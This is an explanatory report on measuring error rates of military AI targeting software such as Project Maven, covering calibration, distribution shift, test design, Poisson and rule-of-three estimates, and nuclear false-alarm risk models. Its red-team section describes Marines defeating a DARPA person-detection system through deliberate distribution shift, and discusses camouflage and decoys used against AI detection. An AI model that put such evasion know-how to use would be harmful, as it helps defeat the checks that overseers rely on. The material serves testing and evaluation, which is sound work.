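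The same ambiguity may explain two different accounts of Maven's first months. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports about 80% accuracy for people, vehicles and buildings one week into combat trials in the Middle East in December 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book, describes the first deployment in Somalia that same month. Operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. Even after it began to help, more than half of its detections were wrong. The locations differ, but both figures could be true of the same software. If a scene has 100 real objects and the software finds 80 of them but also draws 100 boxes around nothing, it has found 80% of the objects, and 56% of its boxes are wrong.

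The error rate for video also depends on whether misses are counted per frame or per object. Manson explains in an interview with Hendrix (*Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, 2026) that the early algorithms assessed each frame separately, so the box around an object flickered on and off. If software detects a man in 60% of frames, it misses him in 40% of them, but anyone who watches for a few seconds will see the box, so a count per object would record no miss.

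The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over part of Maven in 2023, is the obvious source of newer figures. Its director at the time, Whitworth (2025), said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that "we all want a report card", but he then reported on speed rather than accuracy, saying that the models' latency, the time they take to process an image, had improved by 80% in a year. He also announced that the agency had accredited two AI models, one of them used by Maven. In 2026 the agency invited companies to have computer vision models accredited within 90 days, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for ‘always-on’ intelligence*. Accreditation presumably involves measuring accuracy, but no newer accuracy figure for Maven seems to be public.

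The 60% figure is therefore probably out of date. CSIS writes that by all accounts the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024. That is plausible, given how much AI has improved since then, but the claim comes without an updated figure.

### Why two in five strikes do not hit the wrong target

If the 60% figure were current and measured precision, 400 of every 1,000 boxes would be wrong. Even then, two in five strikes would hit the wrong target only if people accepted every box and struck everything in it.

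Analysts are supposed to check the labels. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which the software picked out a decommissioned tank and asked soldiers to confirm the choice before it sent a message to a rocket launcher. If reviewers accept all 600 correct boxes and reject half of the 400 wrong ones, 25% of the accepted targets are wrong. If they reject 84% of the wrong ones, the share falls to about 10%, and if they reject 95%, to about 3%.

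Evidence from Ukraine suggests that people rejected many of Maven's wrong detections. Long after Maven arrived there, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, according to The Economist's review of Manson's book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026). At that rate, 27 square kilometres would yield about as many wrong detections as the 267 targets that the 18th Airborne Corps passed to Ukraine on its busiest day. The Corps was searching a far larger area, so its staff must have discarded nearly all the wrong detections. Otherwise, most of the targets they passed on would have been worthless.

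Some object errors also make no difference to a strike. A tank that the software mislabels as an armoured personnel carrier is still a military target, and a tank it misses does not lead to a strike.

Strikes can also go wrong because of errors that the object score doesn't measure. The school in Minab was on the target list because of an old database entry, and no test of image recognition would have checked that entry. The location can also be wrong. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, another review of Manson's book, reports that Maven's targeting in Ukraine was off by as much as 50 metres. With an error that large, a strike can miss a correctly labelled vehicle and hit the house next to it. The share of strikes that hit the wrong target could be well below 40%, or above it in a campaign that relied on poor records.

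### Confident 90% of the time, right 25% of the time

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile viewed from an oblique angle. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program was correct about 25% of the time on the new data.

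The 90% in that headline was the software's own confidence score on data it was mostly getting wrong, not the developers' estimate or the score on an earlier test. Simpson said that the software "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He said only that it had performed well under the original conditions, so the size of the drop is unknown. Its cause is also uncertain, because the angle and the number of missiles changed together.

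A confidence score can be so wrong because of how software usually calculates it. Many image classifiers give each possible label a raw score and then convert the raw scores into percentages. With two labels, "missile" and "truck", and raw scores *m* and *t*:

confidence in "missile" = *e*^*m* / (*e*^*m* + *e*^*t*)

If *m* is 3.2 and *t* is 1.0, the confidence is 90%. The formula only compares the labels with each other. It does not measure how closely the image resembles the ones the software learned from, so an image taken from an unfamiliar angle, or of something that is neither a missile nor a truck, can also score 90%. Simpson did not say whether the Air Force program worked this way.

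Engineers call a score *calibrated* if the software is right in 90% of the cases that it scores at 90%. They can check calibration only on the data they have, and it may not hold on other data. An officer who trusted the Air Force program's scores would have expected ten errors in 100 reports and seen 75. Raising the alert threshold would have done little to reduce the error rate if the wrong reports scored about as high as the right ones.

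The underlying problem is distribution shift, the mismatch between development data and field data. It takes several forms in the accounts of Maven:

- The background changes. Models that had succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan managed 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.
- The objects change. In Ukraine, the algorithms struggled with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.
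- The view changes. Ocean spray on the lens of a drone boat sometimes interrupted the tracking of a ship.

The usual remedy is more training data. According to Bateman and Manson, at the start of the war in Ukraine the algorithms were not adapted to snow or to the tanks in the long column then trying to reach Kyiv, so the Americans gathered satellite images and had the algorithms retrained overnight. But such data are often scarce. Defense One points out that a car company can photograph as many pedestrians as it likes, while pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle are much harder to get. Developers increasingly fill the gap with artificial images, which may differ from real ones.

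### What a field test would have to measure

The Defense Science Board (2024) distinguishes developmental testing, which checks whether a system meets its design requirements, from operational testing, which is meant to show how it performs in realistic use. A target-recognition program could pass developmental tests on oblique images and fail operational tests on overhead ones.

Test scenes therefore have to resemble those the system will meet, and testers have to report results separately for each kind of weather and terrain. On the figures above, the same software would score 60% overall if three-quarters of the scenes resembled Afghanistan and the rest resembled the Philippines, and 40% if the proportions were reversed. Both averages are higher than the 30% a commander in the jungle should expect.

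Getting a separate result for each combination of conditions takes many scenes. Five kinds of weather, six kinds of terrain and four camera angles make 120 combinations, which require 12,000 scenes at 100 per combination. Testers can use fewer scenes if they vary several conditions at once according to a plan and estimate the effect of each condition from all the results. Such a plan could also have shown whether the angle or the number of missiles caused the Air Force program to fail.

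A test also needs plenty of scenes with nothing to find. *Point, click, destroy* describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second. This is good evidence that Maven is fast, but the team chose the video because there was a man in it. Measuring how often the software reports shepherds who are not there requires hours of video of empty hillside, and showing that it does so very rarely requires a great many hours.

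The answer key has to be independent of the people and software under test. If analysts who are right 84% of the time write the key, even a perfect system will score only 84%. On a test range, staff can park the vehicles themselves and record where they are, but an old tank on a range may be easier to recognise than one whose crew is hiding it.

The scenes should also be new to the developers. In 2021 and 2022, the Maven team narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for Ukraine. If 1,500 algorithms all had a true accuracy of 60%, and the team tested each on 100 images and kept the 24 best, those 24 would average about 72% on the test by luck alone. The real algorithms varied in quality, but the selected algorithms' scores would still tend to be too high until someone retested them on new images.

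Finally, tests need to include the people who will use the system. In an Air Force trial of AI that drafts strike plans, some plans did not account for details such as cloud that would hamper an infrared-guided weapon, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Counting only the plans the software completed would have missed this. Testing operators when they are tired and have a realistic workload would also show how many wrong labels they miss.

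The Pentagon has published more about how to run such tests than about their results. In February 2025, it issued the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which lost much of its staff in 2025, also prepared a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) endorses much of the approach described here, including statistical test design and properly designed surveys of operators' workload and fatigue. It acknowledges that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible" and recommends simulations checked against physical tests. It has entries on ten department-wide programmes and 28 Army programmes, but none on Maven. Testers may well have measured Maven's error rates in secret, but outsiders are unlikely to obtain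 them because, as Kraus notes, Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years.

### Red-team trials

An ordinary field test measures how often a system fails when nobody is trying to fool it. In a *red-team trial*, people try to make it fail. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military AI, describes one such trial in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). For six days, a group of US Marines helped engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, train a system that detects people. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. They used simple methods to look or move unlike the people in the training data, deliberately causing distribution shift.

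Eight failures in eight attempts is alarming, but the result applies only to people who are trying to avoid detection and have had time to plan how. Even for them, eight attempts is a small sample, and a true failure rate of about 70% could have produced the same result.

Other military red-team exercises have published findings without error rates. In a Pentagon pilot whose results came out in early 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested language models for use in military medicine and reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. These findings are useful for fixing the models, but their number depends on how long people looked. In 2025, DARPA began a programme called SABER to build a red team for AI-enabled battlefield systems.

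To turn a red-team result into a frequency, an analyst also needs to know how often adversaries try. Let *q* be the share of observations in which someone is trying to deceive the system, *a* the error rate when someone tries, and *n* the error rate when nobody does. The overall error rate is the sum of two products:

error rate = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *n*

The red-team trial estimates *a* and the ordinary field test estimates *n*, but neither gives any information about *q*. Suppose a system misreads 40% of observations in a red-team trial and 2% in an ordinary test.

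| Observations with an attempt (*q*) | Errors due to attempts | Other errors | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 2.0% | 2.04% |
| 5% | 2% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 20% | 1% | 21% |
| 100% | 40% | 0% | 40% |

The 40% rate has little effect on the total number of errors if attempts occur in one observation out of 1,000, but if they occur in one out of 20, they cause half of all errors.

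The war in Ukraine is probably close to the bottom row for hidden vehicles. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are all camouflaged. He expected it to work better in large offensives, where targets are in the open. Military Times suggests that the same may be true of Iran's fixed military installations. A value of *q* from one war could therefore be badly wrong for another, even with the same software and red-team result.

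The analyst has to do the calculation separately for misses, which camouflage causes, and false alarms, which decoys cause. An army might camouflage nearly all of its vehicles but own only a few decoys. If a red team tested only camouflage, the analyst would have no value of *a* for false alarms.

The red team's error rate may be a poor estimate of what an enemy would achieve. Red teams may know more about the system than an enemy does, which would make the trial too pessimistic. But an enemy can repeat whatever works. Suppose the 40% is an average of two methods that the red team tried equally often, one that succeeds 10% of the time and one that succeeds 70%. An enemy who learned to use the better method in nine attempts out of ten would succeed 64% of the time. With attempts in 5% of observations, the overall error rate would be 5.1% instead of 3.9%. The enemy would also have more reason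 to try, so *q* would probably rise.

Counting past attempts is a risky way to estimate *q*, because the successful ones are the hardest to notice. If an enemy makes 100 attempts and 40 succeed, the defenders might notice all 60 failures but only four of the successes. Their records would show 64 attempts with a success rate of 6%. Estimating both *q* and the success rate from those records would put the share of observations with a successful deception at a tenth of its true value.

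## How can a rate be estimated from few incidents or none?

A few incidents are enough to estimate a rough rate, and a record with no incidents still puts an upper limit on it. Six threat assessment conferences in seven years are compatible with any true rate from about 0.3 to 1.9 a year, and 1,000 trials without an error are compatible with any error rate up to about 0.3%. It is much harder to estimate the rate of something that has never happened and can't be tested, such as a nuclear war started by a false alarm. One public model of that risk has a median of 0.9% a year and a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%, and much of the estimate comes from assumptions about what leaders would do.

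### Six events in seven years

The usual tool for small counts is the Poisson model. It assumes that events happen independently of one another and at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ a year, the probability of exactly *k* events in *t* years is

P(*k*) = *e*^(−λ*t*) × (λ*t*)^*k* / *k*!

NORAD held six threat assessment conferences from 1977 to 1983, which gives a best estimate of 6/7, or 0.86 a year. Other rates could also plausibly have produced six. At 0.31 a year, the average over seven years would be 2.2 conferences, and six or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. At 1.87 a year, the average would be 13.1, and six or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval is therefore 0.31 to 1.87 a year. More data narrows it slowly, and even 60 conferences in 70 years would leave a range of about 0.65 to 1.1.

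The interval accounts only for chance. One of the six conferences followed a correct detection of Soviet missiles, and without it the estimate falls to 0.71, with an interval of 0.2 to 1.7. A bigger problem is that all six conferences fell in 1978, 1979 and 1980. At a constant rate, there is only about a 3% chance that six events would all fall within three consecutive years, so the rate probably changed, or one event made the next more likely. But the next three years without a conference are weak evidence of improvement, because they are compatible with any rate up to about one a year.

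### When the count is zero

Suppose a system makes an error with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, if a system makes no errors in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3/n. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. The bound is therefore about 1% after 300 error-free trials and one in a million after about three million. A single error in those three million would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million, and the testers would need about 4.7 million trials in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to one in a million.

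Barrett and colleagues applied the rule to nuclear war. They assumed that the US and Soviet or Russian warning systems had worked in much the same way from 1975 to 2012. In those 37 years neither country launched missiles because of a false alarm, which puts the upper bound at about 8% a year. They checked their own model against this bound and its mean of 2% fell below it, but they conceded that many readers would find 8% too high for the check to be very useful.

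The rule works only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand frames from one video of one truck are closer to one trial than to 3,000. Every error must also be noticed. If an armed force learns of only one in 20 wrong strikes, the upper bound on the error rate after *n* strikes with no known errors is about 60/*n*. A campaign of 1,000 strikes with no known errors could therefore have an error rate of up to 6%.

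### Starting from a prior

An upper bound is not a best guess. Bayesian statistics provides one, at the price of a *prior*, a statement of how likely each value of *p* seemed before the data came in. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* cases without an event, the probability density of *p* becomes

*f*(*p*) = (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)^*n*

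The first factor makes the total probability equal 1, and the second is the chance of a run with no incidents. The average of this distribution is 1/(*n* + 2).

The next table compares it with the estimates of someone who expected an error rate of about 1% from the start and was as confident in that as if they had already seen 98 cases without an error.

| Clean cases (*n*) | Average estimate, uniform prior | Average estimate, prior centred on 1% |
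|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 33% | 0.99% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 0.91% |
| 100 | 0.98% | 0.50% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.09% |

After 1,000 cases, two people who started with different priors nearly agree. With no cases or one, the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior. A uniform prior describes ignorance about a rare event poorly, because it gives a 50% chance that the event happens in more than half of cases. Barrett and colleagues had to work with *n* = 0 and *n* = 1 for the decision to launch, the most important step in their model.

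### Why testing runs out

For much targeting software, the rule of three is not very demanding. Showing an error rate below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 representative scenes. It becomes punishing where one failure could be a catastrophe. Civil aviation often requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what evidence could support such a claim. An observer who starts with no particular belief and watches a program run for *t* hours without failing should conclude that

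P(no failure in the next *s* hours) = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

If a system has run for *t* hours without failure, an observer with no confident prior can give even odds that it will run for another *t*. Even odds of a billion hours without failure therefore require a billion hours of observation first, or about 114,000 years. A confident prior shortens the wait, but the estimate then depends mainly on the prior. In one example, engineers want a median of a million hours and will test for only a thousand, so they essentially have to believe in the million before they begin.

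A developer's good record doesn't help much either. If all ten of a company's earlier systems met the requirement, the uniform prior gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it. Even that estimate assumes the new system is like the old ones, and engineers have no accepted measure of how similar two programs are.

Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure became 3.6 times as long between the 40th failure and the 130th, but total testing time became almost 12 times as long. Faults that cause frequent errors tend to appear first, leaving those that rarely cause errors. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

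*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, gives similar figures. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also accepts that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate such reliability.

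Slow systems are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that if software receives only one input a day, and testing one input takes a tenth of a second, the 1.1 million years shrink to 1.3. Image classification can benefit in the same way, since a computer that processes 1,000 stored images a second gets through three million in under an hour. But somebody still has to supply three million correctly labelled images that resemble the battlefield. Looking back after two decades, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) similarly concludes that faster computers had moved the limits, but that doubts about the test equipment and the answer key then mattered more. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that some readers had attributed to them.

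Engineers sometimes try to get around this problem by combining several programs. Suppose three programs vote on each decision, and each is wrong once in a million runs. If their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong on the same run about three times in a trillion. At one run a second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours, a rate nobody could confirm by testing the whole system. But if all three fail on the same inputs, the combined system will fail about once in 280 hours, as often as one program alone.

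Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs to test whether the versions failed independently. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Separate teams can make similar mistakes, and some inputs are harder for every program. Longer tests would not show whether versions of a very reliable system fail independently, because a century of testing would probably not reveal a shared failure that occurs once in ten million hours.

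### A fault tree for a war that has not happened

Nobody can run trials of a nuclear crisis, so analysts break the event into steps for which they have some data. A *fault tree* is a diagram with the feared event at the top and its possible causes below. Where several conditions must all hold, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Where any one of several causes is enough, the analyst adds their rates. In the model of Barrett and colleagues, the rate of inadvertent nuclear war is

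rate of war = Σ (rate of false indications of type *i*) × (probability of each further condition for type *i*)

The sum covers three types of false indication. The first is a threat assessment conference that escalates to a missile attack conference. The second is a missile display conference during a crisis that officers fail to resolve before leaders have to decide. The third is a nuclear terrorist attack that resembles an attack by the other country. Each type counts only if leaders also choose to launch.

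| Input | Values in the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis in a year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Display conferences on possible threats per year, each country | 43 to 255 | NORAD, 1977–83 |
| Threat assessment conferences per year | 0 or 2 | NORAD, 1977–83 |
| Mean time to resolve a display conference | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Earlier models |
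| Chance that leaders launch, in calm times | 0 to 100%, average 33% | One case without a launch (Norway, 1995) |
| Chance that leaders launch, in a crisis | 0 to 100%, average 50% | No cases |

A computer draws a value for every input, calculates the annual probability of war, and repeats this 10,000 times. The median result is 0.009. The mean is higher, at 0.02, because a minority of draws give very high values. The middle 90% of results run from 0.0002 to 0.07.

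With these inputs, the two countries spend an average of about 14 hours a year in crisis, yet crises account for roughly half of the mean risk. In a variant where leaders never believe a warning in calm times, the mean risk falls to 0.01 and the median to 0.003.

Martin Hellman, an engineer who has made his own estimate of the risk, points out that if the risk is 1% a year, a child born today would more likely than not experience a nuclear war over an 85-year life. The chance of war in that time would be 57%. It would be about 2% at the bottom of the 90% range and 99.8% at the top.

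Barrett and colleagues note that their median is close to Hellman's estimate of about 1% a year, although his covers nuclear war from all causes. The agreement is weak confirmation, because they took their figures for the chance of a crisis from him.

### How long an alarm stays unresolved

The crisis branch depends on whether officers checking an alarm can resolve it before the time for a decision runs out. If resolution times follow an exponential distribution with mean *y*, the probability that an alarm is still unresolved after *w* minutes is *e*^(−*w*/*y*).

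Take one country with 143 display conferences a year, the average of NORAD's seven counts. A 20-day crisis would bring about 7.8 of them. With a mean resolution time of 3.5 minutes, the results are:

| Time to decide | Chance that one alarm outlasts it | Expected number in the crisis | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.4% | 0.11 | 10% |
| 8.5 minutes | 8.8% | 0.69 | 50% |
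| 3 minutes | 42% | 3.3 | 96% |

The last column is 1 − *e*^(−expected number). Fifteen minutes is near the low end of the model's decision times for the United States when the apparent attack comes from land-based missiles and leaders will act on one kind of sensor. Three minutes is typical for missiles from a submarine close to the coast. If both countries have alarms at the same rate, the chance that at least one of them faces an unresolved alarm is 19% with 15 minutes to decide and 99.9% with three minutes.

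The 10% figure is very uncertain because it depends heavily on how fast officers resolved alarms in the early 1980s. The model allows mean resolution times from one to six minutes. The chance of an alarm outlasting the 15 minutes is about one in 400,000 if the mean is one minute, and 47% if it is six.

The estimate also depends on how alarm lengths are distributed. Barrett and colleagues assume an exponential distribution, which they acknowledge rests mainly on mathematical reasoning rather than data. The alarm of 3 June 1980 lasted 32 minutes. With a mean of 3.5 minutes, only about one alarm in 9,000 should last that long, but there were only 999 display conferences on possible threats in all seven years. The long alarm could be due to chance, or very long alarms could be more common than the formula implies. The 32-minute figure also depends on what counts as resolved, since the officers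 had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong.

### Other answers from the same counts

In 1986, Wallace and colleagues concluded from NORAD's data that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. They assumed that both superpowers would adopt *launch on warning*, firing before a second kind of sensor confirmed an incoming attack.

Their 50% is the chance of a dangerous alarm once a crisis has begun, so it can't be compared directly with the median of 0.9%. If crises come once in 50 years, it amounts to 1% a year. If leaders launched in only half of those cases, the risk of war would be 0.5% a year. The two models therefore give fairly similar results, as expected given how much the later one borrowed from the earlier.

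Marsh criticised an earlier version of this work, by Sennott and Crissey, for treating every display conference on a possible threat as a false alarm. Her objection is reasonable, because the count includes Soviet tests that were detected correctly. If only a tenth of the conferences involved anything ambiguous, the 96% in the table would fall to 28%. But a real test launch can be as dangerous as sun glare until someone works out where the missile is going.

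Marsh counted only the threat assessment conferences, which she put at one a year. If a president acted on a single one, the average wait for war could be one year. She called this a lower bound, since an alarm would have to last long enough to persuade him. She then assumed he would wait for both kinds of sensor, so two false alarms would have to overlap long enough for him to order a launch. For land-based missiles, the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance is 27/525,600, or about 0.005%, and the expected wait is 19,467 years.

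The gap between one year and 19,467 years comes almost entirely from assuming that the two alarms are independent, the same assumption that failed in Knight and Leveson's experiment. If one false alarm in 1,000 had a single cause that affected both kinds of data, such as a fault in the computers that process satellite and radar data, the expected wait would drop to about 950 years. Marsh's figure is a reasonable estimate of how often two unrelated faults would coincide, but it leaves out shared causes, which are more likely to make both kinds of data wrong at once.

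### Which assumptions carry the estimate

The launch decision probably has the greatest effect on the mean in Barrett and colleagues' model. The averages of 50% and 33% come from the uniform prior and from one Russian president's decision in 1995. If leaders were assumed to launch in only one such case in 100, with every other input unchanged, the mean annual risk would fall from 0.02 to about 0.0005. Barrett and colleagues say that the shortcomings of their method may be most obvious at this step, and that the method is better suited to finding a range than a best estimate.

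Bennett notes that there have presumably been more close calls than the public record shows. Each secret case in which leaders faced a convincing warning and held back would raise the estimated rate of such warnings but lower the estimated chance that one leads to war. Five more cases like Norway's would cut the average chance that a warning in calm times leads to a launch from 33% to 12.5%.

The model also gives odd results when false alarms become rarer, for a similar reason. Suppose one country had 32 threat assessment conferences in 37 years, and none escalated to a missile attack conference. With a uniform prior, the average chance that a conference escalates is 1/34, which gives 0.025 escalations a year. With only 16 conferences, the chance is 1/18, which gives 0.024 a year. Halving the number of alarms barely changes the estimate because it still reflects 37 years without an escalation.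 Barrett and colleagues found a milder effect when they lowered the alarm rates in the full model. They also seem to assume that no escalation has ever happened, although they count the Norwegian rocket as an alarm of that level. Including one escalation would double the average chance.

The model's range for the yearly chance of a crisis is too narrow if the Cuban missile crisis is the only example. The range stops at 6%, but by the Poisson method, one event in 50 years is compatible with a rate of 0.05% to 11% a year. Barrett and colleagues thought their figure was more likely to be too high, since most of those 50 years were during the Cold War, but added that relations could worsen again.

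The model makes false alarms more dangerous in a crisis, because one kind of sensor is then enough, but it assumes they are no more common than at other times. This assumption of independence is also doubtful. Armed forces disperse, exercise and watch one another more closely when tension rises, so there may be more activity to misread just when leaders are most ready to believe a warning. RAND treats changes in tension as an underlying factor in the risk of an accidental launch. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation for terrorist attacks, which might not be independent of a crisis.

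Barrett and colleagues assume that alarm rates stayed constant, so they apply seven years of data, from 1977–83, to a period of nearly four decades. They concede that the rates may have changed, and suggest that NORAD stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s.

Barrett and colleagues had no comparable Soviet or Russian counts, so they used the American ones for both countries. They did allow for geography. In a crisis, Russia's most likely decision time against land-based missiles is 16 minutes, about four minutes less than the American figure. If alarms take a mean of 3.5 minutes to resolve, a Russian alarm is more than three times as likely as an American one to outlast the decision time. The procedures also differ. Russian commanders can transmit a missile attack signal on radar data alone, though they may apply stricter criteria and track the object for longer. Barrett and colleagues argue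 that the two systems are similar enough at the model's level of detail, but accept that the real alarm rates could differ significantly.

Their general answer to these objections is that the errors run in both directions. Uniform distributions probably make some inputs too high, but the model omits many ways a war could start by mistake. They advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values.

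Comparisons between policies are more reliable than estimates of the absolute risk, because an error that affects both sides of a comparison partly cancels out. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to decide, and the model's median would fall from 0.009 to 0.003. A reader who thinks 0.009 is ten times too high can still accept that the change would remove roughly two-thirds of the risk.

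## What happens to an estimate when the system is updated?

An error rate measured before an update is still evidence afterward, but it is usually much weaker evidence than the number of trials suggests. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios could replace only about 120 summer ones, even though the car was the same and summer was probably easier. Retraining an AI model changes the software itself, so the old trials may be worth even less.

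### NORAD's rate was not constant

NORAD's yearly counts of display conferences on possible threats show how fast a rate can change. From 1977 to 1983, the counts were 43, 70, 78, 149, 186, 218 and 255. If conferences had occurred independently at a constant rate, the variance of the counts would roughly equal their mean of 143, but it was about 6,600, or 46 times as large. At a constant rate of 143 a year, about 95% of years would have between 119 and 167 conferences, but only the 1980 count was in that range.

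A burst of conferences about a single event could also inflate the variance, but then the counts would go up and down. The seven counts rise every year, which would happen by chance only once in 5,040 times if they were unrelated. A straight line rising by 37 conferences a year accounts for nearly all of the excess variance, but it is useless for prediction because it gives minus six conferences for 1976.

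Marsh offered three explanations for the rise, and a declassified memo published by the National Security Archive suggests a fourth, the upgrade itself. During a test of NORAD's new computer system, an operator's error caused a satellite ground station in Australia to send test data as real. Officers held a display conference before NORAD declared the data false. Test data also caused the much larger alarm of 9 November 1979.

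| Possible cause | Support | Would it mean more misread signals? |
|---|---|---|
| More missile launches | Marsh; Odom called launches from the Kuril Islands "not unusual" | No, if officers identified them correctly |
| More sensitive sensors | Marsh | Probably some |
| New criteria for holding a conference | Marsh | No |
| Tests of new equipment | The declassified memo | Yes, but perhaps only a few |
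| A new way of keeping the count | None; two separate sources agree on 1979 | No |

Barrett and colleagues' model of nuclear risk draws each of the seven counts with equal probability. This covers the full range but gives 1977 as much weight in estimating later years as 1983, when the count was 79% above the average. If the rise came from real misreadings, their alarm rates are probably too low for the years just after 1983, but if it came from launches and new criteria, the later counts overstate how often signals were misread.

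### The radar filters of February 2023

On 4 February 2023, a US fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina. Fighters then shot down three more objects, over Alaska on 10 February, northern Canada on the 11th and Lake Huron on the 12th, according to European Security & Defence's *Balloon incursions prompt NORAD to look at modernising* (2023).

In between, NORAD had adjusted some of its radars' "velocity gates" so that smaller and slower objects would appear. These gates discard slow-moving returns, most of which are clutter. A retired Canadian general explained in PBS's *U.S. reveals new details about flying objects* that without such filters the data can overwhelm operators. NORAD's commander, General Glen VanHerck, described the change at a briefing on 12 February, transcribed in the Department of Defense's *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland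 Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (2023). He added that people were also looking harder.

More detections therefore need not mean more objects. Suppose 1,000 small, slow objects drift through the area every week. If the old gates let through one in 1,000 and the new ones let through one in 100, operators see one object a week before the change and ten after it. The old settings had certainly missed some objects. Officials found out only afterwards that at least four earlier spy balloons had crossed the United States undetected, according to The Hill's *How China's spy balloon spurred a rapid shift in US sky patrol*.

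VanHerck believed that NORAD had never before fired on an object in US airspace. By the rule of three, almost 65 years without such a shot would put the upper bound on the rate at about one every 22 years. Four such shots then followed over North America in nine days. The calculation was sound for the old settings and level of alert, but both had changed.

It is debatable whether the last three shoot-downs were misread signals. Officials said they did not know what the objects were, saw no military threat and fired partly because the objects could endanger airliners. Task & Purpose reports that the object shot down over Canada may have been a hobby balloon from a club in Illinois. If NORAD kept its raw radar data from January 2023, it could run the data through the new gates to find out how much of the increase came from the settings alone.

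### Pool, start again or discount

Suppose version 1 of a target-recognition program made no errors in 3,000 independent trials, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on its error rate. Version 2 has had only 300 trials, also without an error. Its developers could treat version 1's trials in three ways when estimating version 2's error rate.

| Treatment of version 1's trials | Trials counted | Upper bound for version 2 |
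|---|---|---|
| Pool them with the new ones | 3,300 | 0.09% |
| Start again | 300 | 1% |
| Discount them to a half | 1,800 | 0.17% |
| Discount them to a tenth | 600 | 0.5% |

Pooling records from before and after an update assumes that the update changed nothing that matters. Some fields officially require discarding the earlier records and starting again. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) point out in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that the safety standard IEC 61508 accepts earlier operation as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use were identical. They consider this too strict because small changes rarely reduce reliability drastically.

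Starting the estimate again also becomes impractical when updates are frequent. If staff can label only 1,000 trials between monthly updates, the upper bound on the error rate never falls below 0.3%, however good the software is. During the war in Ukraine, the Americans had some of Maven's algorithms retrained overnight.

Discounting old trials avoids both extremes, but someone has to choose how much weight they get. If each old trial counted as 0.12 of a new one, as in the winter and summer example, 3,000 old trials would count as 360 and the bound would be about 0.45%. Even this overstates the value of the old trials, because their benefit in that example levels off as they accumulate.

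### What a 10% doubt costs

Suppose the developers are 90% sure that version 2 is at least as good as version 1. Starting from a uniform prior, the 3,000 error-free trials make it 95% probable that version 1's error rate is at most 0.1%. The same bound holds for version 2 if version 1 meets it and version 2 is no worse. In the worst case, the probabilities that these conditions fail, 5% and 10%, add up to 15%, which leaves 85% confidence in the bound for version 2.

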